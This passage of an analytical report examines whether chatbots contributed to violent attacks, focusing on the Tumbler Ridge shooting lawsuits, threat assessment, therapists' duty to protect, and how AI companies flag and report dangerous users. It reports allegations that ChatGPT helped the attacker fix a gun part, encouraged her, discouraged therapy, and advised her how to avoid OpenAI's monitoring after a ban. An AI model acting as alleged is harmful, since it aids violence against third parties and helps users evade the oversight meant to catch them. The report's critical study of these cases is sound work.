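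Both sides' evidence is also selective, since the plaintiffs' lawyers chose quotations from thousands of messages and OpenAI chose which totals to report. The quotations are probably accurate, because OpenAI has the originals and could expose a false one, but they may be unrepresentative. A hundred quoted messages would be about a third of one percent of the total.

The court may never decide whether the conversations contributed to the attack. By mid-September, OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). NPR reports that in a December motion the company relied on users' First Amendment "right to receive information and ideas". If a judge accepted that argument, OpenAI could win even if the information had greatly helped Van Rootselaar.

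OpenAI also wants the cases moved to Canada. It argues that much of the evidence on causation is in British Columbia, as are the police officers, mental health providers and school officials whom a California court could not compel to testify (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but those people know things that aren't in the chat logs.

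### Technical help

The plaintiffs allege that Van Rootselaar asked ChatGPT over 100 questions about explosives and modifying her guns and magazines between June 2025 and the attack, or about three a week. They also allege that ChatGPT treated the questions as routine and helped her fix a problem with a home-made gun part that she is believed to have used in the attack.

The repair is the part of the case most like the uplift that controlled trials measure, because it involved a single object that either worked or didn't. She already had access to guns and, if she was telling the truth about explosives, some practical experience. Without a chatbot, she could have tried hobbyists' websites and videos, or asked on a forum, though a forum would probably have been slower and riskier for her.

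Police could check whether the part failed before the conversation and worked afterwards. Her browsing history might show whether she had already looked elsewhere and got stuck. Researchers could then ask people with comparable experience to fix a harmless fault of similar difficulty, give some a chatbot and others only a search engine, and compare how many fixed it and how quickly. If nearly everyone with a search engine fixed it within an hour, the chatbot probably helped her very little.

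Investigators would also need to establish whether the part affected how many people she shot. Some of that evidence is in police files. In July, a group of news organisations went to court for information about the guns she used and those police seized from her home, according to The Canadian Press' *Media consortium seeks Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooting documents* (2026).

### Planning

Van Rootselaar had played out the attack dozens of times in exchanges with ChatGPT, according to court documents described in CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that some of the scenes ChatGPT wrote closely resembled what later happened at the school.

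A resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because school shootings have a lot in common and there were many scenes to compare. If each of 30 independent stories had a 10% chance of a striking match with the attack by coincidence, the chance of at least one such match would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A resemblance would be stronger evidence if a specific and unusual detail had appeared first in one of ChatGPT's replies, then in Van Rootselaar's notes, and finally in the attack. If she had supplied the detail herself, ChatGPT would only have been writing up her plan.

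She also discussed more ambitious attacks, on a university dormitory, shopping centres and a Calgary high-rise, but in the end she attacked a school in her own town. ChatGPT does not seem to have made her able, or at least willing, to carry out the more elaborate plans. Her choice fits the sceptics' view that attackers usually settle for something simple. Months of planning larger attacks may also have made a smaller one seem easier to her, but that would have affected her resolve more than her knowledge.

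Less than three hours before the attack on the school, she asked ChatGPT about the timing of school shootings, and it answered. Anyone who had been to school could probably have worked out the answer, so it made her almost no more able to carry out the attack. Answering still looks like one of the most serious failures in the case, because she had a long history of violent messages and the request should have been easy to recognise. A refusal might not have stopped her. The times of the two killings at home would show whether she had already begun killing when she asked.

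### Avoiding detection

Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT from a second account that OpenAI had closed her first for violent content. According to the complaint, ChatGPT congratulated her and advised her on how to avoid being caught again. It also told her, correctly, that if nobody had contacted her, the company had almost certainly not involved the police.

She opened the second account before she received this advice, so ChatGPT can't have taught her to do that. OpenAI could determine whether the rest of the advice worked. If its systems had been giving her messages high risk scores, and the scores fell after the conversation although she was still writing about killing people, the advice probably helped her. If the systems had ignored the second account from the start, the advice made little difference.

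The advice was about escaping OpenAI's monitoring, which could detect her only because she used ChatGPT. Compared with keeping her plans in a paper notebook, using ChatGPT created a chance to catch her in June 2025, though its advice may then have reduced the chance of catching her again. Overall, using ChatGPT would have made her harder to catch only if it also helped her hide from people who might otherwise have noticed her, such as the police or her family.

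The same reasoning applies to the plaintiffs' central complaint, that OpenAI said nothing to the police. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), teachers, students and a principal claim that a warning could have prevented the attack. They may be right. The police already knew the household and had removed guns from it once, so they might have taken a new report seriously. But a company can be at fault for not preventing an attack even if its product didn't make the attacker more able to carry it out.

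### Encouragement

The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar she would be famous and admired if she killed enough people. They say that in another exchange it told her she was "not just thinking anymore" and that this was dangerous. When she said she might attack a shopping centre, it allegedly replied that it was taking her seriously and would not call the police. If these quotations are representative, ChatGPT warned of the danger and kept talking, which resembles hedged compliance, where it gives a warning and then the answer.

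She might have found similar encouragement elsewhere. Online communities that admire mass killers existed before ChatGPT, and the woman in Washington allegedly supported the plan. The chatbot was probably unusual in that it was available at any hour and wrote about Van Rootselaar personally.

She had been talking to ChatGPT about violence since at least early 2025, so her messages from that spring don't show whether she already wanted to kill people or got the idea from the chatbot. Diaries, searches and the memories of people who knew her in 2024 would be better evidence of what she was like before those conversations.

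Her habit of making ChatGPT try again could be useful to researchers. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a message on one attempt and answer the same message on the next. Whether she first got a refusal was therefore partly a matter of chance. OpenAI could find groups of very similar messages and compare what she wrote over the next day after a first reply that refused with what she wrote after one that answered. If she regularly asked fewer practical questions after a first refusal, that would suggest the chatbot's replies affected her plans. The comparison would have to count a first refusal as a refusal even when she later got an answer, because her persistence was not a matter of chance.

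This method could show an effect on Jesse Van Rootselaar's messages over hours or days, but not whether she would have attacked the school without the previous year of conversation, because there is no version of her without that year to compare her with.

### Discouraging therapy

Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she would probably go to jail if she were honest with a mental health professional. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT called therapy a trap and offered to find her support from people who wouldn't report her. OpenAI's 500 messages urging her to get professional help don't disprove that allegation. One reply confirming her fear might have mattered more to her than dozens of standard recommendations.

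Of the five alleged contributions, this one depends most on records outside the chat logs. The reply would look important if Van Rootselaar was seeing a professional and stopped soon after the conversation. It would look much less important if she had stopped a year earlier, or if she kept going and never mentioned her plans. Her fear also had some basis, since professionals can sometimes report a patient who threatens others, but a sensible friend might have admitted this and still told her to go.

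### Attackers who already had skills or help

Less is publicly known about other cases, though some are easier to interpret. In several, people asked a chatbot for technical information but already had training or accomplices.

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people had minor injuries. Las Vegas police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public, along with warnings. Livelsberger had many years of military training and access to far better instruction than a chatbot could provide, and the explosion gave little sign that ChatGPT had improved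 his device.

In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. According to an FBI affidavit, he had asked an AI chat program about explosives, and another man had supplied him with materials, which a chatbot can't do. The affidavit shows that he asked questions, but not whether he used the answers. To find that out, an expert would have to compare the chatbot's replies with the bomb.

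A car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort killed at least 13 people in November 2025. India's National Investigation Agency alleges in a charge sheet that the group behind the attack used a chatbot. This is the prosecution's case, not a finding. The group's alleged members included several doctors. Like the former Boko Haram members whom Juelich interviewed, members of such a group can divide up the work and check a chatbot's answers. An investigator would want to know whether the group was stuck on something before it asked the chatbot.

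### Young attackers with simple weapons

In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. He had used ChatGPT to prepare for the attack and to write a manifesto, according to Finnish news reports. He probably didn't need technical advice, since a teenager can get a kitchen knife and already knows his own school. The chatbot may have helped him stay interested in the plan over several months, or helped him write a manifesto that made the plan feel more serious. Dated drafts would help to show whether his plans became more definite after he worked with the chatbot or whether he only asked it to tidy up what he had already decided.

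The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people, has also led to lawsuits. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI responds that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence is probably easier to make than in Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over gun violence. But a chatbot could give someone decisive help by answering questions that all looked innocent, so what a company knew doesn't settle whether its product helped.

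### Companions and delusions

Two cases involve hardly any technical help from a chatbot. Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, had opened his Replika account only about three weeks earlier. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that he had had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic. Prosecutors told the court that he had applied for jobs that would bring him close to the royal family. So the chatbot probably didn't give him the idea. It could still have kept him from abandoning the idea, since it responded admiringly when he said he was an assassin.

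In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. His mother's estate alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT strengthened his paranoid belief that she was part of a plot against him. He needed no instructions to kill somebody he lived with, so any effect ChatGPT had must have been on what he believed and intended.

Soelberg's case is perhaps the best example so far of how a conversation could matter more than information, because the alleged delusion was about his mother, whom he killed. He also posted videos of some of his conversations before the killing, so the public record doesn't come only from lawyers. However, he had a history of serious mental health problems, and people with paranoid delusions sometimes suspect their relatives without a chatbot's help. The evidence that the chatbot had an effect would be much stronger if the full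 logs showed that ChatGPT first suggested his mother was involved, or that it talked him back into the idea after he had begun to doubt it.

### Plots that chat records exposed

Conversations with chatbots can also alert others to a possible attack. In 2025, monitoring software at a school in DeLand, Florida, flagged a 13-year-old boy's question to ChatGPT about killing a friend in class. A police officer at the school responded, and deputies arrested the boy, who said he had been joking.

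Perhaps he was. That is the difficulty with counting prevented attacks: if the police step in early, nobody finds out what the person would have done. Some of these people would have attacked, and many wouldn't. (In this case the school's software raised the alarm, so the same boy using a phone at home might have gone unnoticed.)

Prevented attacks are also less likely to become public in any detail. If a company reports a user, the police visit and no attack follows, there may be no trial and no bereaved family to sue for the logs. The same is true if a chatbot talks someone out of an attack. Suppose that 100 people discuss an attack with a chatbot, 95 give up or are stopped by the police, and five go ahead. Reporters might publish extracts from only those five people's conversations. Readers would then think that people who discuss attacks with chatbots generally carry them out, even if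 the chatbot had helped to stop half of the 95.

### What thirty cases can show

Tech Against Terrorism lists at least 30 plots and attacks involving AI, in which more than 70 people died. The list disproves the claim, reasonable in early 2025, that terrorists' use of AI is only theoretical. It can also show which tasks people use AI for and which kinds of people use it. The count probably understates use, because investigators don't always search a suspect's chatbot accounts or publish what they find.

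The 70 deaths occurred in attacks where someone used AI, but nobody has established how many would have happened without it. A single bombing can also account for a large part of such a total, so the total is a poor guide to the average case.

The number of attacks and plots involving a chatbot will almost certainly rise even if AI has no effect on violence, because people are asking chatbots the questions they used to type into search engines. If there are 100 attacks and plots every year, and the share of attackers who use a chatbot to prepare goes from 10% to 40%, the number of recorded cases rises from 10 to 40 although the total hasn't changed. Police have been finding search histories on attackers' computers for decades, and few people conclude that search engines caused the attacks.

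Some attackers will have a chatbot account by chance. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion monthly users (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*), or roughly one in eight people worldwide. The share is higher in rich countries and among young people. So an attacker's having an account is, by itself, almost no evidence that a chatbot contributed to the attack. A request for help with the attack is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that the answer helped.

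Even if chatbots cause some attacks, it would be hard to tell which ones. If using a chatbot makes people with harmful intentions R times as likely to attack, then (R − 1)/R of their attacks would not have happened without it. If R is 1.1, for example, 11 attacks happen instead of 10, so one in 11 is extra. The table applies this to 30 attacks by chatbot users.

| Effect of the chatbot on the chance of an attack (R) | Share of attacks that would not otherwise have happened | Out of 30 attacks |
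|---|---|---|
| No effect (1) | 0% | 0 |
| 10% more likely (1.1) | 9% | About 3 |
| 50% more likely (1.5) | 33% | 10 |
| Twice as likely (2) | 50% | 15 |
| Four times as likely (4) | 75% | About 23 |

A 10% increase would be a serious public danger, yet someone who blamed the chatbot in any one of these cases would be wrong ten times out of 11. Some American courts have used the same arithmetic in lawsuits over toxic chemicals, where a plaintiff must show that the chemical was more likely than not the cause of an illness. By that standard R would have to be more than 2. (The formula leaves out attacks that would have happened anyway but that a chatbot made deadlier, which may be the more plausible claim about the gun part in Tumbler Ridge.)

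The details of a particular case can justify a firmer conclusion than the average does. If a chat log showed someone giving up on a plan, getting an answer that solved the problem, and resuming the plan the same evening, that would be strong evidence that the chatbot helped, whatever R is for everyone else. None of the public records described above is quite that clear, though the repair in Tumbler Ridge might turn out to be such a case.

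### Whether attacks have become more common or more deadly

If chatbots had greatly increased violence, the number of attacks should have risen since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In the United States, which has some of the best records, it has fallen. The FBI counted 48 active-shooter incidents, in which someone tries to kill people in a populated place, in 2023 and 24 in 2024. A database kept by the Associated Press, USA Today and Northeastern University lists 17 mass killings in 2025, the fewest since 2006. It defines a mass killing as one in which at least four people die, not including the killer.

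The attacks didn't become deadlier either, at least at first. The incidents counted by the FBI killed 105 people in 2023 and 23 in 2024, so the average fell from about 2.2 deaths per incident to one. But one attack in Lewiston, Maine, accounted for 18 of the deaths in 2023, so a change from one year to the next is weak evidence of a trend.

The Institute for Economics & Peace recorded 7,555 deaths from terrorism worldwide in 2024, 13% fewer than the year before, although the number of countries with at least one attack rose from 58 to 66. These figures depend mostly on a few wars and insurgencies, especially in the Sahel region of Africa, so a change among lone attackers in Europe or North America would hardly affect them.

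American violence had risen sharply during the pandemic and was falling for other reasons, so the decline doesn't suggest that chatbots have made people less violent. But it does make a very large increase in violence from chatbots less likely. If half of would-be attackers used a chatbot and it doubled their chance of attacking, the total number of attacks would be 50% higher than without chatbots. To hide that increase, other causes would have had to reduce violence by even more than the recorded decline, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

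A small effect could easily go unnoticed. If the same half of would-be attackers became 10% more likely to attack, the total would rise by 5%. In a country that would otherwise have 40 such attacks a year, that is two more, while chance alone often moves the total up or down by six. Detecting the difference would take decades of steady conditions, but chatbots change every few months, so figures for 2024 and 2025 can't show what models released in 2026 will do.

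## What other people notice and do that a chatbot does not

Some planned attacks never happen because a friend, parent or teacher learns of the plan and tells someone who can stop it. Researchers call it *leakage* when a would-be attacker reveals the intention to someone else beforehand, in speech, in writing or through heavy hints.

### Who knew beforehand

For *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), the US Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center examined 67 plots against American schools that people had stopped between 2006 and 2018. In 94% of the cases the plotters had communicated their intentions, and about three-quarters of the plots were discovered because of it. Friends and classmates were the most likely to hear or read these communications. School police officers reported the plot, or responded to somebody else's report, in nearly a third of cases. Many cases ended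 in criminal charges, and the center urges schools to step in before a student's behaviour warrants them.

The 94% is probably too high for plotters in general, because a plotter who tells nobody is hard to stop and so rarely ends up in a study of stopped plots. Studies of attacks that went ahead don't have this problem. *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (Vossekuil, Fein and colleagues, 2002), written for the Secret Service and the Department of Education, covers 37 school attacks between 1974 and 2000. In 81% of them, at least one other person had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning the attack. That person was nearly always a friend, schoolmate or sibling, and the information rarely reached an adult.

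Adults seem to leak their intentions less often than minors do. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, FBI, 2018) examined 63 shooters and found leakage by 88% of those under 18 but only 51% of the adults. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings in the United States* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) found it in 47% of 170 mass public shooters. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) covers 119 terrorists who acted alone, and reports that family or friends knew of the intention in 64% of cases.

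The definitions differ, but in each study roughly half or more of the people who carried out attacks had let somebody know beforehand. Peterson and colleagues found that this leakage was associated with suicidal feelings and with having had counselling, and suggest that it may often be a cry for help. If so, a chatbot could interfere with it, because someone who wants a response and gets one from a chatbot may feel less need to say the same thing to a friend.

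### Why people who know stay silent

In the FBI's study, the most common response to worrying behaviour was to talk to the future shooter directly, which happened in 83% of cases. Somebody told the police in 41% of cases, and in 54% somebody who had noticed the behaviour did nothing about it. These figures overlap because several people usually noticed something in each case.

For *Prior Knowledge of Potential School-Based Violence*, Pollack, Modzeleski and Rooney (2008) interviewed 15 people who had known about planned or completed school attacks. Some had not believed the attack would happen, or had thought it was further off than it was. Whether they came forward also depended on how they expected the school to treat them. Fifteen interviews can't show how common each reason is, but none is surprising. Most teenagers who say they want to blow up the school don't mean it, and a friend who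 reports a joke may lose the friendship.

Friends can also make things worse. Some of the school plots that were stopped involved more than one person, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly had an accomplice in Washington state.

Even when someone reports a threat, the authorities may not act on it. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI's tip line that Nikolas Cruz might carry out a school shooting. The FBI later admitted that its staff had failed to pass the warning to the local office. Five weeks after the call, Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida.

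People who want help may avoid asking a professional. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, list long waits, high prices, and fears about anonymity and stigma among the things that keep people from seeking care. Someone with violent thoughts may also worry that a therapist will call the police.

### How threat assessment works

The Secret Service researchers who founded threat assessment distinguished *making* a threat from *posing* one. Many people who make threats never intend to act, and some of the most dangerous people never threaten their targets, so assessors look mainly at what the person has been doing.

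Suppose a student tells a classmate that he will shoot people at school on Friday, and the classmate tells a teacher. The teacher tells the school's threat assessment team, which typically includes an administrator, a counsellor and a police officer. If the danger looks immediate, the officer acts at once. Otherwise, the team finds out exactly what the student said and to whom, then interviews him, his parents, his friends and his teachers. The team asks whether he has a grievance, has researched past attacks or can get a gun, whether something has recently gone badly wrong in his life, and whether anyone close to him is worried. It also looks for reasons to be less worried, such as an adult he trusts or plans for next year.

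The team then decides whether the threat was a passing outburst or reflects a sustained intention to hurt someone. After an outburst, an apology and a conversation with his parents may be enough. If he does intend violence, the team may warn the people he named, have his family remove guns from the house, arrange treatment, and deal with the bullying or failing grades behind his grievance. Someone stays in contact with him, and the team changes the plan if he gets better or worse.

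*A Randomized Controlled Study of the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines* (Cornell, Allen and Fan, 2012) is the best trial of this approach. The researchers randomly assigned 40 schools either to train a team in one version of the method or to wait, then followed 201 students who had made threats. Students in schools with trained teams had about four times the odds of receiving counselling and about a third the odds of a long suspension.

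The trial shows that threat assessment changes how schools treat students who make threats, usually for the better. It doesn't show that the method prevents attacks, because attacks are far too rare for a trial of 40 schools to detect a difference. Studies that follow the same people before and after an intervention generally find less worrying behaviour afterwards, but people come to a team's attention when they are at their worst, and many would have calmed down anyway. The stopped plots are better evidence that intervention can work, at least where the student already had a weapon and had set a date. But nobody knows how many of the other plotters would have attacked.

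Professionals also predict violence less accurately than one might hope. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others*, followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. Of the patients clinicians had thought likely to be violent, 53% were, compared with 36% of similar patients who had not raised concern. Threat assessment depends less on a single prediction, because a team can keep gathering information and change its mind.

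### The same five tasks

| | Friend | Clinician | Crisis line | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing change over time | Good, if they meet often | Good, but only from one appointment to the next | Poor: the counsellor may never have spoken to the caller before | Possible if it keeps a memory, but only from what the user writes |
| Asking directly about intent | May be afraid to ask, or not know how | Has training in asking | Has training in asking, mainly about suicide | Can ask, but often does not |
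| Limiting access to weapons | Can offer to store a gun, or tell the family | Can make a plan with the patient and family | Can talk the caller into putting a weapon out of reach | Can only suggest it |
| Staying in touch | Can call or turn up | Has appointments, and can follow up a missed one | Sometimes calls back | Usually waits for the user to return |
| Alerting others | Free to tell anyone, but may stay silent | May, and sometimes must, break confidentiality | Can send emergency services if the danger is immediate | Usually depends on its company, which may review the conversation and call the police |

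Asking about intent is probably the task that chatbots could learn most easily. The threat-assessment specialist who reviewed the simulated shooting plan for Mother Jones said that somebody should ask a troubled young person what is wrong, show that they care, and at the right moment urge the young person to tell an adult. The specialist knew of no evidence that chatbots could currently do this adequately. Chatbots can write the sentences, and Claude calmed staged conversations about extremism, but we don't know whether those sentences work as well when they come from a chatbot instead of a person.

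Chatbots may also get better at noticing change. OpenAI has given ChatGPT *safety summaries*, which carry notes on earlier warning signs into later conversations, because a risk can build up over many messages that look harmless on their own. For now the company uses them for self-harm and harm to others. But a friend can notice things that nobody would type, such as the dismissed technician no longer sleeping, or still having a company laptop on the kitchen table.

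The friend can also offer to drive the laptop back. Removing the means of an attack doesn't require changing the person's mind or knowing for certain what they intend. *Extreme Risk Protection Orders Intended to Prevent Mass Shootings* (Wintemute et al., 2019) describes 21 cases in which Californians had threatened a mass shooting and a judge ordered them to give up their guns. None of the 21 had carried out the threat by the time of the study. The study had no comparison group, so some or all of them might never have carried it out even without the order. A chatbot can tell a user to hand over a gun, but it can't check that the user did.

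### The duty to protect

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student in Berkeley, California, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought him rational and let him go, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her in October.

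Her parents sued the university. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that therapists could have a duty to warn a patient's intended victim. After rehearing the case, it replaced this in 1976 with a broader duty to protect. If a therapist concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to somebody, or should have by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the person, calling the police or having the patient admitted to hospital. Other American states have since adopted different rules, and some allow therapists to break confidentiality but don't require it.

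In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) compares homicide rates in states that adopted duty-to-warn rules at different times and estimates that a mandatory duty raised homicides by 5%, perhaps because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided dangerous patients. An effect that large is hard to believe. If, for illustration, people who would otherwise have confided in a therapist committed 5% of homicides, the rule would have had to double the number they committed. States that adopted the rule may also have differed in other ways that affected homicide rates. But the mechanism is plausible and could apply to chatbots too.

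AI companies have no legal duty as clear as the one *Tarasoff* placed on therapists. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) describes chatbot companies as lacking clear legal obligations to report planned violence. According to the plaintiffs' filing in the Tumbler Ridge case, as quoted by NPR, ChatGPT told the shooter that platforms were "legally obligated" to report credible threats of mass violence. The California court in *Tarasoff* based the therapist's duty on a special relationship with the patient and on professional skill in judging danger. A company could argue that it has neither, since it has never met its users and most of its staff have no clinical training. Plaintiffs could answer that the company has a written record of everything the person told it, which a therapist lacks.

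A law requiring companies to report threats would have to define when a company knows about one. If the duty began only when an employee read a conversation, a company could reduce its legal risk by having employees read fewer conversations. If it began with an automated flag, the company would have to report an enormous number of harmless people.

American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026. Software can detect many of these images by matching them against a list of known ones, but this method can't identify a person who is about to commit murder. American law generally allows services to report threats to life to the authorities but doesn't require them to.

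The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring hosting services to inform the authorities when they become aware of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. It is less certain whether the rule covers private conversations with a chatbot, because legislators wrote it for services that store users' posts and files. Dukić and colleagues point out that standalone chatbots often fall outside Britain's online safety law.

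After the Tumbler Ridge attack, Canadian ministers threatened legislation unless OpenAI made changes, The Logic reported. Van Dort (2026) argues in *Closing the Reporting Gap* for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. About a dozen OpenAI employees had looked at the future shooter's messages before the company decided not to report them, so the failure was more in judgement or policy than in detection. A legal duty to report might have changed that decision, but it would do little about conversations that a company's systems never flag.

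### How companies find and report dangerous users

According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators originally searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. When they flag an account, a trained reviewer reads the messages in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A few cases then get a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to judge the risk. If the company finds an imminent and credible risk to others, it tells the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

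OpenAI's main change was to relax its criteria so that users can meet them while revealing less. In a letter to Canada's AI minister dated February 26, 2026, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, explained that the company had done this since closing the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, because a person planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon and a date in the same conversation. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

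OpenAI has added ways to reach people other than the police. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a message if reviewers find signs of acute distress. Since May, adults have been able to name someone the company may notify, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). This is the closest a chatbot comes to alerting a friend, but the user has to choose the friend in advance, and somebody planning an attack probably won't.

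OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories.

In one case, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans with ChatGPT for two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators could not tell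 whether he had brought up killing each time or was answering the chatbot's questions.

A case in Florida looks more clear-cut. In *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, the Korean reporter 박 (2026) describes a 25-year-old financial analyst who told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went and described waiting for her in a car park. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, the police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said that he owned none. So even here nobody can be sure that OpenAI prevented a killing, though it would be hard to argue that the company should not have reported him.

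OpenAI has also decided not to report some users. Mother Jones, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a Texas teenager who spent hours asking ChatGPT to write scenes in which he attacked his school. Company leaders did not contact the authorities, and he is not known to have hurt anyone since. That outcome doesn't show the decision was right, because even if one in ten such teenagers went on to attack, not reporting them would appear justified in the other nine cases.

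Anthropic reports users to the police too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found at least nine police reports that the company had filed during the year about threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats made in conversations with Claude, and the company identified the users even when its security staff doubted that the threat was credible. An employer has good reasons to be cautious about its employees' safety, but a company that reports doubtful threats against itself will find it harder to explain why it needs near-certainty before reporting a threat against a school.

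In October OpenAI promised to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to including the figures outsiders would need most, such as how often police found a weapon or a real plan, and how often they found nothing.

### Why most flagged people are harmless

Areias and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Sword Health, built a detector that reads a whole conversation for signs of self-harm or harm to others. They tested it on 400 artificial conversations that psychologists had labelled. It flagged 92% of the conversations involving harm to others and correctly cleared 93% of the rest. Of the conversations it flagged for harm to others, 84% were flagged correctly.

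That last figure depends heavily on the mix of conversations. About a third of the artificial conversations involved harm to others, but the share among real users is tiny. The table applies the detector's error rates to a million users. All the other numbers are invented: 100 users are dangerous, a first human review forwards 90% of the dangerous people and 1% of the harmless ones, and an in-depth investigation then reports 60% of the dangerous people and 2% of the harmless ones.

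| Stage | Dangerous people remaining | Harmless people remaining | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the automated detector | 92 | 69,993 | 0.13% |
| After a first human review | 83 | 700 | 11% |
| Reported to the police | 50 | 14 | 78% |

The detector is right about 93% of the time, but after the first stage it has flagged about 760 harmless people for every dangerous one. It wrongly flags only 7% of harmless people, but they far outnumber dangerous people.

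After the later stages, most of the people the company reports are dangerous, but half of the dangerous people go unreported. If the company reported everyone who passed the first review, it would catch 83 dangerous people instead of 50, but it would also send the police after 700 harmless people instead of 14. OpenAI's looser criteria move in that direction, though presumably much less far.

Reviewing the flagged accounts also takes a lot of time. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the 70,000 accounts take about 5,800 hours. For a billion users, the same work would take roughly 2,900 people a year, and the OpenAI team that the Pulitzer Center describes is tiny. A company with so few reviewers has to set its detector to flag far fewer accounts, so it will miss more dangerous people before human review.

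The table probably overstates how well human reviewers do. The harmless people the detector flags are the ones who write most like attackers, including novelists, people who rant, and people with frightening thoughts that they would never act on. The reviewer sees the same text as the detector and may make the same mistakes. It is also uncertain which conversations are truly risky. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as risky if any one psychologist thought so. When they required a majority for the same conversations, only 55% of the detector's alarms about harm to others were correct.

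A school's threat assessment team also has to find the few dangerous people among many harmless ones, but it has two advantages. Somebody who knows the person is usually already worried, so dangerous people are far more common among those the team assesses than among chatbot users. The team can also look outside the conversation, for example by asking a parent whether there is a gun in the house. A chatbot company can't do that, which is a good reason for it to involve somebody who can.

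How strong the suspicion should be before acting on it depends on the response. Asking the user a direct question hardly burdens a harmless person, so a chatbot could do so on very slight suspicion, but an armed police visit at night could itself get somebody killed. Dukić and colleagues recommend an intermediate response, in which companies could refer people to support before there is any sign of imminent harm.

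The 200 referrals also look small next to the violence that users must commit. The United Nations estimated the world's homicide rate at 5.8 per 100,000 people in 2021. If ChatGPT's billion or so users killed at even a fifth of that rate, they would commit about 2,900 homicides in three months. OpenAI's referrals can therefore prevent only a small part of all killings. This doesn't show that OpenAI missed thousands of warnings, because most killers probably never mention their plans to a chatbot, and many have no plan.

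### Privacy and unmonitored models

Many people use a chatbot like a diary. A former member of OpenAI's review team told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that the work felt like reading people's diaries for a living. To find 92 dangerous people in every million, the detector in the invented example would have strangers read the messages of some 70,000 harmless ones. Some of those messages would be about abuse, illness or an affair. Violent thoughts that horrify the person having them are a common symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and users who describe such thoughts to a chatbot have particular reason to fear being misread.

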